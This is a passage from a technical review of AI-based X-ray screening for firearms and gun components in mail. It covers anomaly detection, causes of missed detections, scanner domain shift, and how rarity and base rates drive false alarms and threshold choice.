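A single score for a parcel does not show the reviewer where to look, and one small part may hardly change the score. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues, 2024) therefore scored each object separately.

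The first step is to find all the objects, whatever they are. Ordinary detectors learn to treat everything unlabelled as background, so they may never draw a box around an unfamiliar part. The Durham team used an *open-world* detector, which learns to predict how well a box fits an object instead of what the object is. It estimates how well the box is centred and how much it overlaps the object's true box, then combines the two estimates into a confidence score.

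The second step is to learn which objects are normal, without using class labels:

1. The network describes each object in the training scans as a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorts the objects into groups with similar descriptions.
2. For each group, the software fits a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions.
3. It draws 10,000 random points from the distribution and keeps the least likely. This *synthesised outlier* is the description of an imaginary object that does not quite belong to the group.
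4. A small network learns to separate the real objects from the outliers.

The outliers are lists of numbers, not pictures, so the developers do not have to imagine what the next weapon will look like. To judge a new object, the software calculates its *energy*:

E = −log Σₖ exp(wₖfₖ)

Here fₖ is a score for how well the object fits group k, wₖ is a learned weight, and the sum runs over all groups. A higher energy means the object is more unusual. Suppose there are two groups and both weights are 1. An object with scores of 5 and 0 clearly fits the first group and has an energy of about −5.0. An object with scores of 0.5 and 0 fits neither group well and has an energy of about −1.0.

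The team trained the system on Durham's baggage scans without guns or gun parts, then tested whether it could find them. The best version had an average recall of 58.9%, compared with 35.4% for the best earlier method. On SIXray scans, again with guns left out of training, it reached 35.6%, while the earlier methods stayed below 1%. Their detectors had learned to find only the classes they were trained on and rarely drew a box around a gun.

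*Average recall* is the share of items found, averaged over lenient and strict overlap rules, with up to 100 boxes allowed per scan. The strict rules lower it and the generous number of boxes raises it, so it is not the detection rate an operator would see. The team also set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary objects passed as normal and the other 5% raised false alarms. The system was worse at finding familiar items, with an average recall on SIXray of 55.2%, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier method. That is a good reason to run anomaly detection alongside an ordinary detector rather than in place of one.

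### The Durham postal study

The Durham group then applied the two-step approach to mail in *Semi-supervised Object-Wise Anomaly Detection for Firearm and Firearm Component Detection*, by Gaus, Isaac-Medina and colleagues (2025). Most existing systems are for places where bags go through one at a time under controlled conditions. Mail arrives in a continuous, disordered flow on conveyors that are already in place, and the group considers it impractical to adapt the existing systems to this.

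Their software first uses an open-world detector to find every object in the cluttered image. A second network then scores how unusual each object is, without assigning it to a class. The group tested the system on a UK government evaluation dataset and on parcel scans they had collected themselves. They report a recall of 77.76%, an accuracy of 75.93% and a false positive rate of 1.98%.

These three figures cannot all describe the same two-way test, in which each item either has a target or does not and the software either flags it or does not. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. If p is the share of items with a target, then

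accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × true negative rate

The true negative rate is the share of harmless items that the software does not flag, here 100 − 1.98 = 98.02%. If half the items had a target, accuracy would be 87.89%. Whatever share of the items had a target, accuracy would have to lie between 77.76% and 98.02%, but the reported accuracy is 75.93%, which is below that range.

The explanation may be that the figures come from different datasets, thresholds or versions of the software, or that accuracy measures something stricter, such as whether the box was in the right place. The paper's abstract lists the three figures together without tying them to either dataset. It also does not specify whether they are based on objects or parcels, which makes a large difference to an operator.

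If the rates are per object and errors are independent, a harmless parcel with ten objects would have about an 18% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.9802¹⁰), the same as in Griffin's test. For a parcel with three gun parts, the chance of at least one correct alarm would rise to about 99% (1 − 0.2224³). In practice the errors would not be independent, because clutter that obscures one part may obscure the others too. If the rates are per parcel, the software misses more than one target parcel in five, and a 1.98% false alarm rate would still produce many alarms on a busy belt.

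The study remains the closest published match to finding firearm components in mail, and it suggests that object-by-object anomaly detection can work on parcels. It is not yet a sound basis for estimating how many alarms a sorting centre would have to handle.

### Looking inside a single object

Software that only draws a box around a whole object can miss something added inside it, because a laptop or hairdryer with an extra component may still look much like any other from the outside. The Durham group has studied this problem in electrical goods, using software that judges an item piece by piece. *On the Impact of Object and Sub-component Level Segmentation Strategies* (Bhowmik, Gaus and colleagues, 2019) reported that this software found about 98% of anomalies, with a false positive rate of about 3%.

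In *Joint Sub-component Level Segmentation and Classification for Anomaly Detection*, Bhowmik and Breckon (2022) used 7,022 scans of items such as phones, irons and toasters, some with additions such as screws, metal plates or marzipan. Their software first finds the item and cuts it out of the scan, then divides it into small patches of similar pixels and classifies each patch as normal or anomalous. One network learns to do the dividing and the classifying together.

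When the classifier assessed each appliance as a whole, it detected 97.3% of the anomalies, with a false alarm rate of 16.6%. Assessing patches raised the detection rate to 99.0% and lowered the false alarm rate to 4.5%. Replacing the false-colour images with the scanner's raw data (the two energy readings and the estimated atomic number) raised the detection rate to 100%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 6.1%.

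Part of that improvement may come from a change in what the rates count. If 4.5% is the rate per patch, and an appliance has 20 patches with independent errors, the software would flag at least one patch in about 60% of harmless appliances. This form of anomaly detection also learns from labelled examples of both normal and anomalous items, so it may work less well on additions unlike those in training. Neither study tested gun parts. They are relevant to parcels mainly because the finer search could help a reviewer see which part of a complicated object caused the alarm.

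### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

Anomaly detection is useful mainly because it can detect weapons that nobody foresaw, but it cannot tell whether an unusual item is a weapon. Griffin treats illegal, dangerous, valuable and unusual as separate categories. A camera lens may be valuable and an antique clock unusual, but neither needs to be referred to a firearms officer.

In the 2024 experiment, the software of Isaac-Medina and colleagues flagged tablet computers as well as guns and gun parts, because the training data contained no tablets. With guns and gun parts removed, the labelled classes left in that data were knives, ceramic knives, laptops and cameras, so the software learned to treat knives as normal. The scans that developers choose determine what the software treats as normal, so someone has to check them for items it should not learn to ignore.

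Ordinary mail also changes. A new gadget that starts arriving by the thousand would look anomalous until the developers updated the model. Frequent updates would solve that problem, but any gun parts the screening had missed could end up among the "normal" examples.

A detector trained on a known target can raise far fewer false alarms than anomaly detection. According to Griffin, such software found 95% of firearms placed at random in shipping containers, with a false alarm in only one container in 120. Anomaly detection raised false alarms on nearly one parcel in five, although containers and parcels are too different for a direct comparison. Griffin recommends using the two methods together. An operator could use the trained detector for familiar guns and parts, and limit anomaly alarms to the most extreme scores.

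### Comparing the scan with the declaration

Software can also make anomalies more meaningful by judging what is unusual for each parcel. A metal tube is normal in a parcel of bicycle parts but odd in one declared as T-shirts. Customs often has a description of the goods, a tariff code, a weight and a value, but the methods above don't use any of this information.

Software can classify a scan by type of goods and check whether that type matches the declaration. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) cites earlier work on the first step, classifying cargo images by shape and texture. Alternatively, the software can learn what earlier consignments with the same declaration looked like and measure how much the new scan differs from them.

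Most of the work concerns freight. Orange's *Contraband AI efficiently detects anomalies in shipping containers* describes software from Tufts University that looks for differences from the expected cargo. Bipin Gaikwad, one of its developers, says it complements existing security checks and speeds up image reading but "does not automate everything". Griffin suggests related comparisons, such as asking why one pallet of lemons looks different from another, or whether a bag's contents are strange for a business traveller.

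The method probably suits containers better than parcels. A container often holds many copies of one product, so its expected image is fairly well defined, whereas a parcel may hold a single item of almost any kind and be declared only as "gift" or "spare parts". Many mismatches would also come from careless descriptions or attempts to avoid duty. A match is weak evidence that a parcel is harmless, because gun parts and ordinary goods can look alike. The comparison therefore seems more useful for flagging parcels than for clearing them, and a match should not cancel an alarm from a firearm detector.

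### Printed weapons

Printed polymer guns are difficult for all these methods because their designs vary and training scans are rare. *STING-BEE* (2025) introduces STCray, the deliberately difficult dataset on which no detector in a 2026 comparison reached 13%. STCray includes 3D-printed firearms, which its developers consider particularly hard to detect because their outlines are faint and their materials are unusual for a weapon. But the low scores are averages over many kinds of item, so they do not measure how often a detector finds a printed gun.

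Some of these weapons combine plastic and metal, and a detector trained on components may recognise the metal parts. Anomaly detection does not need earlier examples of the design, but its first stage still has to pick out the object from its surroundings.

CT should make that easier, because it separates objects that overlap in a flat scan. Dual-energy CT can also estimate the material at each point, an ability that security software has mainly used to look for explosives. Forensic specialists have used high-resolution CT scans to study seized hybrid guns before dismantling them, but they already knew they had a gun and could take their time. There seem to be no published detection rates for printed guns in CT scans of parcels, so a customs service worried about these guns would need to include them in its own tests.

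## Why firearms and components are missed

A detector misses a gun or component when it draws no box around the item or draws one with a confidence below the threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers some of the low-confidence items, but not those the software never boxed. Misses may occur because the item is covered, turned or small in the image, or because the training data contain too few similar items or come from a different scanner.

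### Overlap and orientation

An X-ray image shows items that would be hidden under other goods in a photograph, but their colours and edges mix with those of their surroundings. *XSeg* notes that this overlap makes models built for photographs lose fine detail.

OPIXray can be used to measure the effect of overlap, because its test scans of knives and scissors are divided into three groups by how much other objects cover the item. In *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, the ten detectors scored only 1 to 5 points lower in mAP50 on the most heavily covered group than on the least covered. The difference may be small because the training scans had the same kinds of overlap. Parcels full of metal goods are probably harder, since the barrel detector had a much higher false alarm rate on parcels than on bags. Deliberate hiding also lowers scores more, with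 results on PIDray 11 to 20 points lower for hidden items than for single items in ordinary scans.

Orientation matters because a flat projection shows an item's outline from only one direction. *Seeing Through the Data*, a Durham University study of three public datasets by Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues, examined the shape of the boxes around missed items. In OPIXray, the width-to-height ratio varied more among missed items than among all test items. Either unusual viewing angles or unusual items could produce this pattern.

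A second view helps with both problems. If the two views are at right angles, an object that is end-on in one is side-on in the other, and goods that cover it in one may lie beside it in the other. Human inspectors routinely use both images, as Peng and colleagues point out, but most public datasets contain only one. Akcay and Breckon cite a detector that used the geometry linking the views and beat its single-view version by 2.2%. The US airport prototype gained almost 4 points for firearms with a second view.

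The gain from a second view can be much larger for a difficult class. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-view X-ray Detection*, raised the score for umbrellas from 33.9% to 58.6%. Their software finds candidate objects in the side view, locates each one in the top view, and passes that part of the image to a separate model trained on difficult classes. Some of the improvement may come from this separate model rather than the extra view. CT should reduce overlap further.

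### Small items

All ten detectors in the 2025 comparison did better on larger items, whichever dataset they used. Isaac-Medina and colleagues examined the misses of six other detectors on three datasets and found that the median missed item was always smaller than the median test item.

Bullets were among the hardest items to detect in the study, partly because of the scoring rules. In PIDray scans with one listed item, the detectors' wrong bullet boxes typically had three to four times the area of a correct box, and a box that large does not count as finding the bullet.

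Image resolution limits how much detail the software can use to detect a small part. Suppose a scan of a tunnel 60 centimetres wide is 1,200 pixels across, the average image width in the dataset of Tao and colleagues. Each pixel then covers half a millimetre, and a part 2 centimetres square takes up 40 by 40 pixels. If the software halves the image's width and height to save computing time, the part takes up 20 by 20 pixels, a quarter as many.

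Developers can avoid this loss by cutting the scan into overlapping tiles and searching each at full resolution. At YOLOv8's speed of 7.5 milliseconds per image, four tiles would take about 30 milliseconds. Tiling cannot restore detail that the scanner never recorded, so the scanner still limits how small a component can be detected.

### Rare classes

A network also does worse on items that are rare in its training data. The training set of Tao and colleagues contains 115,016 mobile phones but only 683 umbrellas, and the AP for umbrellas was 33.9%. Umbrellas are not inherently hard to detect, since an older detector had an AP of 85.2% for them in EDS, where the classes are more evenly represented, even on scanners that it had not trained on. The two datasets may use different scoring rules, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rarity was a major cause of the lower score.

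Firearm components are a concern because they are rare in every public collection. Merged images and new scans can add examples, but more examples do not guarantee a good score. The PIDray training set has more guns (2,178) than batons (1,513). Yet on test scans with one listed item, all six detectors in the Durham study had an average precision of at least 0.97 for batons, and none scored above 0.51 for guns.

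### How far to trust the benchmark scores

The Durham study's gun scores vary widely, both between datasets and within a single dataset. The last column of this table, calculated from the study's figures, compares the median gun area in PIDray's training scans with the median gun area in each test group.

| Test scans | AP for guns, six detectors | Size of training guns relative to test guns |
|---|---|---|
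| SIXray | 0.88 to 0.91 | – |
| PIDray, one listed item | 0.09 to 0.51 | 43% |
| PIDray, several listed items | 0.31 to 0.58 | 44% |
| PIDray, hidden items | 0.55 to 0.76 | 93% |

The detectors did worst on guns in the group that was meant to be easiest. In the two groups with low scores, the typical test gun covers more than twice the area of the typical training gun, while in the hidden group the two are almost the same size. This may be because the test guns are different models or the scans come from a different machine. If so, the low scores reflect a mismatch between training and test data more than any general difficulty in detecting guns.

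The missed guns fit this explanation. The paper's table and formula imply that, for five of the six detectors, the median missed gun in the hidden group had 1.6 to 2.2 times the area of the median gun in that group. The paper's text, however, describes these missed guns as smaller than usual. Small items are missed more often in the datasets as a whole, but apparently not among the guns in this group.

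Mean average precision (mAP) is averaged across all item types, so the weak results for guns are not visible in it. On the PIDray scans with one listed item, mAP was 0.81 to 0.91 for the six detectors. The gun scores on SIXray are much better, but in both datasets the test scans closely resemble the training scans. Neither dataset can be used to predict how many guns a detector would miss on a particular parcel belt.

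### A different scanner

Manufacturers use different X-ray energies, geometries, resolutions and colour schemes, and a scanner's images can change as its parts wear. A detector may learn the characteristics of particular scanners' images along with the shapes of the weapons. Its performance can then fall when the scanner, the parcels or the items change between training and use, a problem researchers call *domain shift*.

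A detector trained on scans from one scanner can still detect complete guns well in scans from another. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained Faster R-CNN on staged bags from a Smiths Detection scanner and tested it on subway scans from a Nuctech machine. Its average precision for firearms was 0.89, compared with 0.91 for the same network trained on the subway scans. When trained on the subway scans and tested on the staged bags, the network scored 0.94, slightly better than the 0.91 it scored when trained on the staged bags.

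Detection was worse on a third scanner, made by Gilardoni. The network trained on staged bags flagged 99.9% of threats on its own scanner but only 81% of the guns and knives on this one. The version trained on subway scans fell from 100% to 63.5%. These tests covered 200 scans with a real weapon, so a loss of this size is very unlikely to be chance. The subway data have no class for gun components, so transfer between the staged and subway scans could not be measured for them, and the encouraging results apply only to complete guns.

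More recent experiments cover more types of item but provide less information about guns. In the 2025 comparison, YOLOv8's mAP50 on EDS, where models are always tested on a scanner not used in training, ranged from 0.45 to 0.62 depending on the pair of scanners. The comparison has no scores for training and testing on the same scanner, so it does not show how much changing scanners lowered mAP50. Some of the variation arises because items appear smaller in images from one of the scanners.

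*STING-BEE* reports much worse results. Its developers trained four ordinary detectors on STCray and tested them on scans from SIXray and PIDray. The detectors located only 1.3% to 4.4% of the items, and the developers' own vision-language model located 8.7%. The vision-language model reached 21.5% when less overlap with the labelled box was required, because many of its boxes were only roughly in the right place. These low scores probably reflect differences in packing and labelling as well as scanners.

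In 2026, Wen and colleagues measured the loss in the other direction. The same vision-language model scored 46.5 for localisation on STCray after training on STCray's own images, and 38.8, about a sixth lower, after training on MMXray without any STCray images. The variety of sites in MMXray may have reduced the loss.

Varied training images seem to help too. *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection* reports that networks detected laptops more reliably on unfamiliar scanners after training on raw energy readings as well as false-colour images, probably because they could no longer rely on one manufacturer's colours.

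### Adapting a detector without new labels

To avoid labelling thousands of scans for every new scanner, researchers have looked for ways to use unlabelled ones. Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-ray*, adapted detectors as follows:

1. A network learns from labelled scans made on the old scanner.
2. A copy of it, the *teacher*, predicts what is in unlabelled scans from the new scanner.
3. A second copy, the *student*, receives more heavily altered versions of the same scans and learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions.
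4. The student also continues to train on equal numbers of labelled scans from the old scanner, so that it does not drift away from the correct answers.

On the six scanner pairs in EDS, this raised the average mAP from 40.2% to 56.4%. AP rose from 16.5% to 41.4% for knives but fell from 85.2% to 77.1% for umbrellas, so an operator would have to check each class after an update. Replacing the detector's old network with a transformer raised the average mAP to about 72.5%, a further gain as large as the one from the adaptation.

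The method may work less well for guns in the mail. EDS scans contain more than two listed items on average, so the student has many examples to learn from. Unlabelled parcels from a real belt would contain hardly any guns, and the student would learn to ignore any that the teacher missed. A customs service would probably still need to scan some real guns and components on its own machines to retrain and test the detector.

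### Public datasets against customs images

In *Research on Enhanced Contraband Dataset ACXray Based on ETL*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the value of local data for customs work. They connected 50 customs X-ray machines to a central store and built a dataset of 34,900 images, of which 21,000 contain a knife, liquid, gun, phone or power bank. They then trained Mask R-CNN networks on three datasets, one per dataset, and tested each network on 400 real customs images.

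| Training data | Accuracy on test images from the same dataset | Accuracy on 400 customs images |
|---|---|---|
| SIXray (subway bags) | 71.7% | 55.4% |
| OPIXray (airport luggage) | 66.3% | 51.2% |
| ACXray (customs) | 70.4% | 70.3% |

The networks trained on public data lost 15 to 16 points when tested on customs images, while the one trained on customs data lost almost nothing. With 400 images, chance could shift a score by about 5 points, which is too little to explain the advantage of local training but could explain the difference between SIXray and OPIXray.

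Some of the drop may come from missing classes, as well as from scanners and packing. SIXray and OPIXray have no labels for liquids, phones or power banks, and OPIXray has none for guns. The figures are also accuracies, not detection rates, and they cannot be simple shares of the 400 images, because 55.4% of 400 is not a whole number.

Song and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a network works better on customs images after training on customs images. They conclude more broadly that their dataset gives a network a strong ability to generalise, but showing that the advantage holds elsewhere would require a test at another country's customs service.

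An accuracy of 70% also means many errors, though accuracy may be higher than average for guns. After training on SIXray, HiXray and ACXray together, the network had an accuracy of 91.3% for guns and 65.5% for knives. Adding merged and recoloured images raised these figures to 92.8% and 67.7%.

There seems to be no published test of how well a gun detector trained on passengers' bags finds guns in parcels. Until there is one, detection rates for luggage are weak evidence of how the software will perform on parcels, and each parcel service needs to test it on its own scanners and parcels.

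### Why the miss rate in service is unknown

Researchers can count misses in laboratory tests because someone has labelled every gun in the scans. In live screening, officers seldom open a parcel that raised no alarm, so a missed gun usually reaches the addressee without leaving a record. Seizure figures include only guns that were found, and they can leave out guns the software detected, because a reviewer may dismiss a correct alarm.

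If reviewers never made that mistake and every seizure began with an alarm, then

seizures = parcels scanned × prevalence × detection rate

A service knows how many parcels it scans and how many guns it seizes, but not how many guns the parcels contain or what share of them it detects. If it scans 10 million parcels and finds 90 guns, there may have been 100 guns and a detection rate of 90%, or 900 guns and a detection rate of 10%.

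Some missed guns are found later, through a tip-off or a police search. Investigators could then look up the original scan and check whether the software had raised an alarm. Such cases are not a random sample, but they would give developers examples of real misses. However, the scan may no longer exist. Song and colleagues found that customs machines typically store images locally and soon overwrite them.

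Opening parcels at random would give an unbiased estimate in principle, but guns are too rare for this to work. Suppose one parcel in 100,000 contains a gun or component. Officers who opened 300,000 parcels would expect to find

300,000 × 1/100,000 = 3

Opening 300,000 parcels at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 officers working for a year. Officers would expect to find three guns, but there would be a 5% chance of finding none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). If they found three and the software had flagged two of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Measuring a rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points would take around 140 guns, which would mean opening about 14 million parcels.

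Officers would find even fewer guns if they opened only parcels without an alarm. If the software already catches 90% of the guns, only about one unflagged parcel in a million contains one, so officers would find an average of 0.3 guns in 300,000 openings. They could instead open parcels that scored just below the threshold, where misses should be more common, but this would not show how many guns the software never boxed. The practical alternative is a seeded test, in which the service puts parcels with known targets into the real stream and counts how many the software flags.

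## Why most alarms are false

Guns are so rare in the mail that even accurate software raises far more false alarms than correct ones. If software wrongly flags 2% of harmless parcels, it will raise about 20,000 false alarms for every million parcels scanned, and those million parcels may contain only a handful of guns.

### How rarity lowers precision

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the detection rate D, the false alarm rate F and the prevalence P. A share P × D of all parcels contain a target and raise an alarm. A share (1 − P) × F contain no target but raise an alarm anyway. Therefore

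precision = (P × D) / (P × D + (1 − P) × F)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Suppose that ten of a million parcels contain a gun or component. This prevalence is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real one. For the other two rates, take the figures from the Durham postal study, a detection rate of 77.76% and a false alarm rate of 1.98%, and assume that both are per parcel:

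correct alarms = 10 × 0.7776 ≈ 7.8

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.0198 ≈ 19,800

Only about one alarm in 2,500 is correct, even though the software wrongly flags just 2% of harmless parcels. This is because very few parcels contain firearms or their components. Someone who concludes from the 2% figure that an alarm is 98% likely to be right ignores this rarity, a mistake statisticians call the *base-rate fallacy*.

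Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, also writes the rule in terms of odds:

odds after an alarm = (D / F) × odds before the alarm

Here D / F is about 39, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a parcel contains a gun by about 39. That is strong evidence, but the odds before the alarm were 1 to 99,999, so they rise to only about 1 to 2,500.

Better detection hardly changes this result. If the software found all ten targets, one alarm in about 2,000 would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1%, with detection unchanged, would make one alarm in 130 correct. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) concluded that the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. The problem arises wherever targets are very rare. *Provocative radio transients and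 base rate bias* (2012) gives the example of a hypothetical search for alien radio signals, with ten real ones in a million and an error rate of 0.1%, in which about 1% of the detections would be genuine.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) states that researchers still have no clear idea of what a "low" false alarm rate is. A suitable rate can be calculated for a given prevalence. In the example, half of the alarms would be correct if the software wrongly flagged about one in 129,000 harmless parcels. For one alarm in ten to be correct, it could wrongly flag about one in 14,000. The Durham rate of one in 50 is far higher than either.

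The same detector looks much better in a test with many guns. In the UK government dataset that Akcay and Breckon describe, 6.5% of the images show a firearm. If the Durham rates held at that proportion, 73% of alarms would be correct. The table shows how precision falls as targets become rarer, with the detection rate fixed at 77.76%.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms at F = 1.98% | Correct alarms at F = 0.1% |
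|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 26 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 14 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,547 | 1 in 130 |

### The work behind each gun

If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each image, checking 19,800 false alarms takes 55 hours. If officers instead open every flagged parcel, at five minutes each, the work takes 1,650 hours, or about 210 hours for each gun found. The mail facility near O'Hare airport receives a million parcels in about a week, so opening every flagged parcel there would occupy about 41 people full time. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewing the images would take about 3 hours, and opening the parcels would take about 83.

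Despite its low precision, the software saves nearly all the time people would need to check every image. Looking at all million images for ten seconds each would take almost 2,800 hours, compared with 55 for the flagged ones. However, the software misses about two of the ten guns.

False alarms also have costs beyond staff time. A committee of the US National Academies studied them in the CT machines that search checked airline bags for explosives. It listed the costs of equipment for diverting bags, secure rooms for opening them and tracking to return each bag to its flight. The Transportation Security Administration told the committee that each percentage point of the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year. A parcel service has similar costs for diverting, opening and resealing boxes, although a late parcel matters less than a bag that misses its flight.

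### How false alarms add up

A false alarm rate can refer to a parcel, an object, an image or a single detector, and the smaller the unit, the more chances each parcel has to raise an alarm. If the software wrongly flags a share F of harmless objects, it correctly ignores a given object with probability 1 − F. If errors are independent, it ignores all k objects in a parcel with probability (1 − F)ᵏ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

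1 − (1 − F)ᵏ

If the Durham rate (F = 1.98%) is per object, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% for a parcel of five objects, 18% for ten and 33% for twenty. If every parcel held ten objects, about 181,000 parcels in a million would be falsely flagged, instead of 19,800. Only about one flagged parcel in 23,000 would contain a gun the software had detected.

The formula also applies to several detectors that search the same image. In *Automatic threat recognition of prohibited items at aviation checkpoints with x-ray imaging*, Liang, Heilmann and colleagues trained one detector for firearms and another for knives and other sharp objects. The first wrongly flagged 1% of bags and the second 3%. Together they would wrongly flag almost 4% if their errors were independent. Each class of goods that customs adds to the search can therefore make it harder for reviewers to keep up with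 gun alarms, because the same people review all the alarms. Removing a detector that rarely finds anything helps, and China Customs has removed some of its noisier algorithms.

Extra views of a parcel also add false alarms, but they can improve detection. Liang and colleagues used a scanner that takes four views. When each view was treated as a separate image, the firearm detector caught 91.9% of the views with a gun at a false alarm rate of 1%. When an alarm in any view counted as an alarm for the whole bag, it caught 95.5% of bags with a gun, still at a false alarm rate of 1% per bag. If the threshold had stayed the same and errors in the four views had been independent, the false alarm rate would have risen from 1% to almost 4%, so the team must have used a stricter threshold or the errors must have overlapped heavily.

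The 1% false-alarm rate deserves some trust because it comes from 15,000 scans of real passengers' bags. At these rates, about one alarm in 1,050 would be correct in the example of a million parcels. Parcels may well cause more false alarms than bags.

Errors are seldom fully independent. For a fixed error rate per object, positive dependence, in which false alarms tend to occur together, makes at least one false alarm less likely than the formula predicts, although Pollanen states the opposite. If one metal bracket in a box of ten identical brackets triggers an alarm, the others probably will too, so the false alarms are concentrated in fewer parcels. In the extreme case where the software flags all ten or none, the chance per parcel is F. Whatever the dependence, the chance of at least one false alarm among ten objects lies between 1.98% and 19.8%.

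Dependence between alarms makes the workload less even. A retailer may ship thousands of copies of a new gadget that resembles a gun part, and the resulting alarms would reach reviewers within days of each other. A site that staffs for the average number of alarms would then fall behind.

### What sets off a false alarm

The software may raise an alarm where nothing resembles a gun, on a harmless object that looks like one, or on a real gun part that the addressee is allowed to own. These cases need different remedies, so a false alarm rate that combines them is of little use to an operator.

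False alarms often come from how items appear in the image. The National Academies committee found that explosives-detection software sometimes treated neighbouring items as one suspicious object. In a two-dimensional scan of a parcel, two overlapping tools can form an outline that neither has alone. A second view or a CT scan may separate them.

Other alarms occur because X-rays cannot penetrate an item. Thick metal, crystal and some kinds of glass appear as black areas, and X-Ray Screener's *X-Ray Limitations* advises staff to search such a bag by hand and scan it again without the dense item. The National Academies committee counted these bags and badly positioned ones separately because the machine could not make a decision about them. Better recognition software would not reduce the number of such bags.

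Some false alarms have a recurring cause that developers can remove. *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats* (2019) examined how often ordinary freight contains dense objects the size of a nuclear threat. In roughly 0.6% to 1.8% of containers, the largest dense object was part of the container's own frame. Software could learn to ignore the frame, which might bring the false alarm rate for large objects below 1%. But small dense objects were so common in real cargo that their false alarm rate stayed well above an acceptable level. Small gun parts probably pose the same difficulty in parcels.

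Harmless objects that look like guns or gun parts include toy pistols, hand tools and machine parts such as tubes, brackets and springs. Gaus and colleagues tested their detection networks on 200 scans of bags containing L-shaped metal brackets, which can resemble a gun or gun part from some angles. The networks wrongly flagged between 5% and 21% of these scans, compared with at most 0.36% of harmless scans in their ordinary test sets.

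The brackets may not explain the whole increase, because the bracket scans came from a scanner that the networks had not trained on, and the test included no ordinary harmless bags from that machine. The test still shows how much a false alarm rate depends on what the harmless bags contain. A vendor can achieve a very low rate on parcels of clothes and books, but the rate may rise before Christmas, when people send more toys. Training on scans of common look-alikes, labelled as harmless, should reduce these false alarms.

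An alarm for a lawful gun part is a correct detection, but it counts as false if the definition requires the item to be unlawful. Suppose the million parcels also hold 100 gun parts that their buyers are allowed to own. The software would flag about 78 of them, so about one alarm in 230 would be for a real gun part, but only about one in 2,560 would be for an unlawful one. Better image recognition cannot close the gap between these two rates.

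It is unclear how common each cause is. The National Academies committee, which gathered its evidence in 2008 and 2009, found that US explosives scanners recorded plenty of data on false alarms but that nobody collected and analysed it comprehensively, and the committee could not say how much each cause contributed. It also noted that false alarm rates could be substantially higher in airports than in certification tests. An operator should therefore record the cause of each false alarm on its own belt.

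### Choosing a threshold

A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows the trade-off between finding more guns and raising more false alarms by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. *Cost Curves* (2006) explains that the plot preserves all the information about a detector's performance, while a single average score loses some of it. For parcels, only the far left of the curve, where the false alarm rate is lowest, is relevant, because even a 5% rate would mean 50,000 false alarms per million gun-free parcels.

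High detection rates can come with more false alarms than parcel screening could handle. *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (2019) describes software that searches CT scans of luggage for chosen materials, with a setting that adjusts the balance between misses and false alarms. When saline was the only target, the software's highest detection rates were 85% and 87% on two test sets, with false alarm rates of 18% and 16%.

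The curve shows which combinations of the two rates are possible, but choosing among them requires a judgement about how bad each error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the standard rule. Let p be the probability that a parcel contains a target. Flagging the parcel has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it pass has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

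p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Sheng and Ling's *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* gives this version, which assumes that correct decisions have no cost. Opening a parcel takes time even if there is a gun in it, but ignoring that time makes a negligible difference when a miss costs thousands of times as much as a false alarm.

If a needless opening costs €5 and a missed gun costs €50,000, officers should open any parcel with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of containing a gun. In the running example, one flagged parcel in 2,500 contains a target, so opening every flagged parcel would be worthwhile on average. If a missed gun cost only €5,000, the cut-off would be about one in 1,000, and opening them all would not be worthwhile. An agency that opens every flagged parcel is in effect treating one missed gun as at least as costly as 2,500 needless openings. The implied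 cost of a miss is higher still for parcels that barely exceed the threshold for flagging, because they are less likely than the average flagged parcel to contain a gun.

The rule needs a true probability, and a detector's confidence score is usually nothing of the kind. Developers often train on data full of targets. In one Durham dataset that Akcay and Breckon describe, 53% of the image patches show a knife, gun or gun component. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for a different prevalence, and the correction is simplest in odds:

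new odds = old odds × (odds of a target in the mail / odds of a target in the training data)

Suppose half the training scans contain a gun and the software gives a parcel a 99% chance of containing one, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one parcel in 100,000 in the actual mail contains a gun, the corrected odds for that parcel are about 1 to 1,010, or a chance of roughly 0.1%. This correction assumes that guns and harmless goods look the same in the training scans as in the mail, but a change of scanner or a move from bags to parcels can easily alter how they look.

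Developers can avoid some of these problems by trying many thresholds on separate data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Sheng and Ling found that this method clearly beat Elkan's formula on nine of twelve datasets and tied on one. None of their datasets involved X-ray images, and the costs of the two errors differed by at most a factor of 20, far less than in the search for guns. An operator would also need enough scans of real targets, in realistic proportions, to make the method reliable.

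Prevalence matters as much as cost. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best decision depends only on the ratio

(P × C_miss) / ((1 − P) × C_false)

Halving the number of guns in the mail has almost the same effect on the best threshold as halving the harm done by a missed gun. Even an agency that knew exactly how much harm a missed gun and a false alarm each cause would still need to estimate how common guns are in the mail to calculate the threshold.

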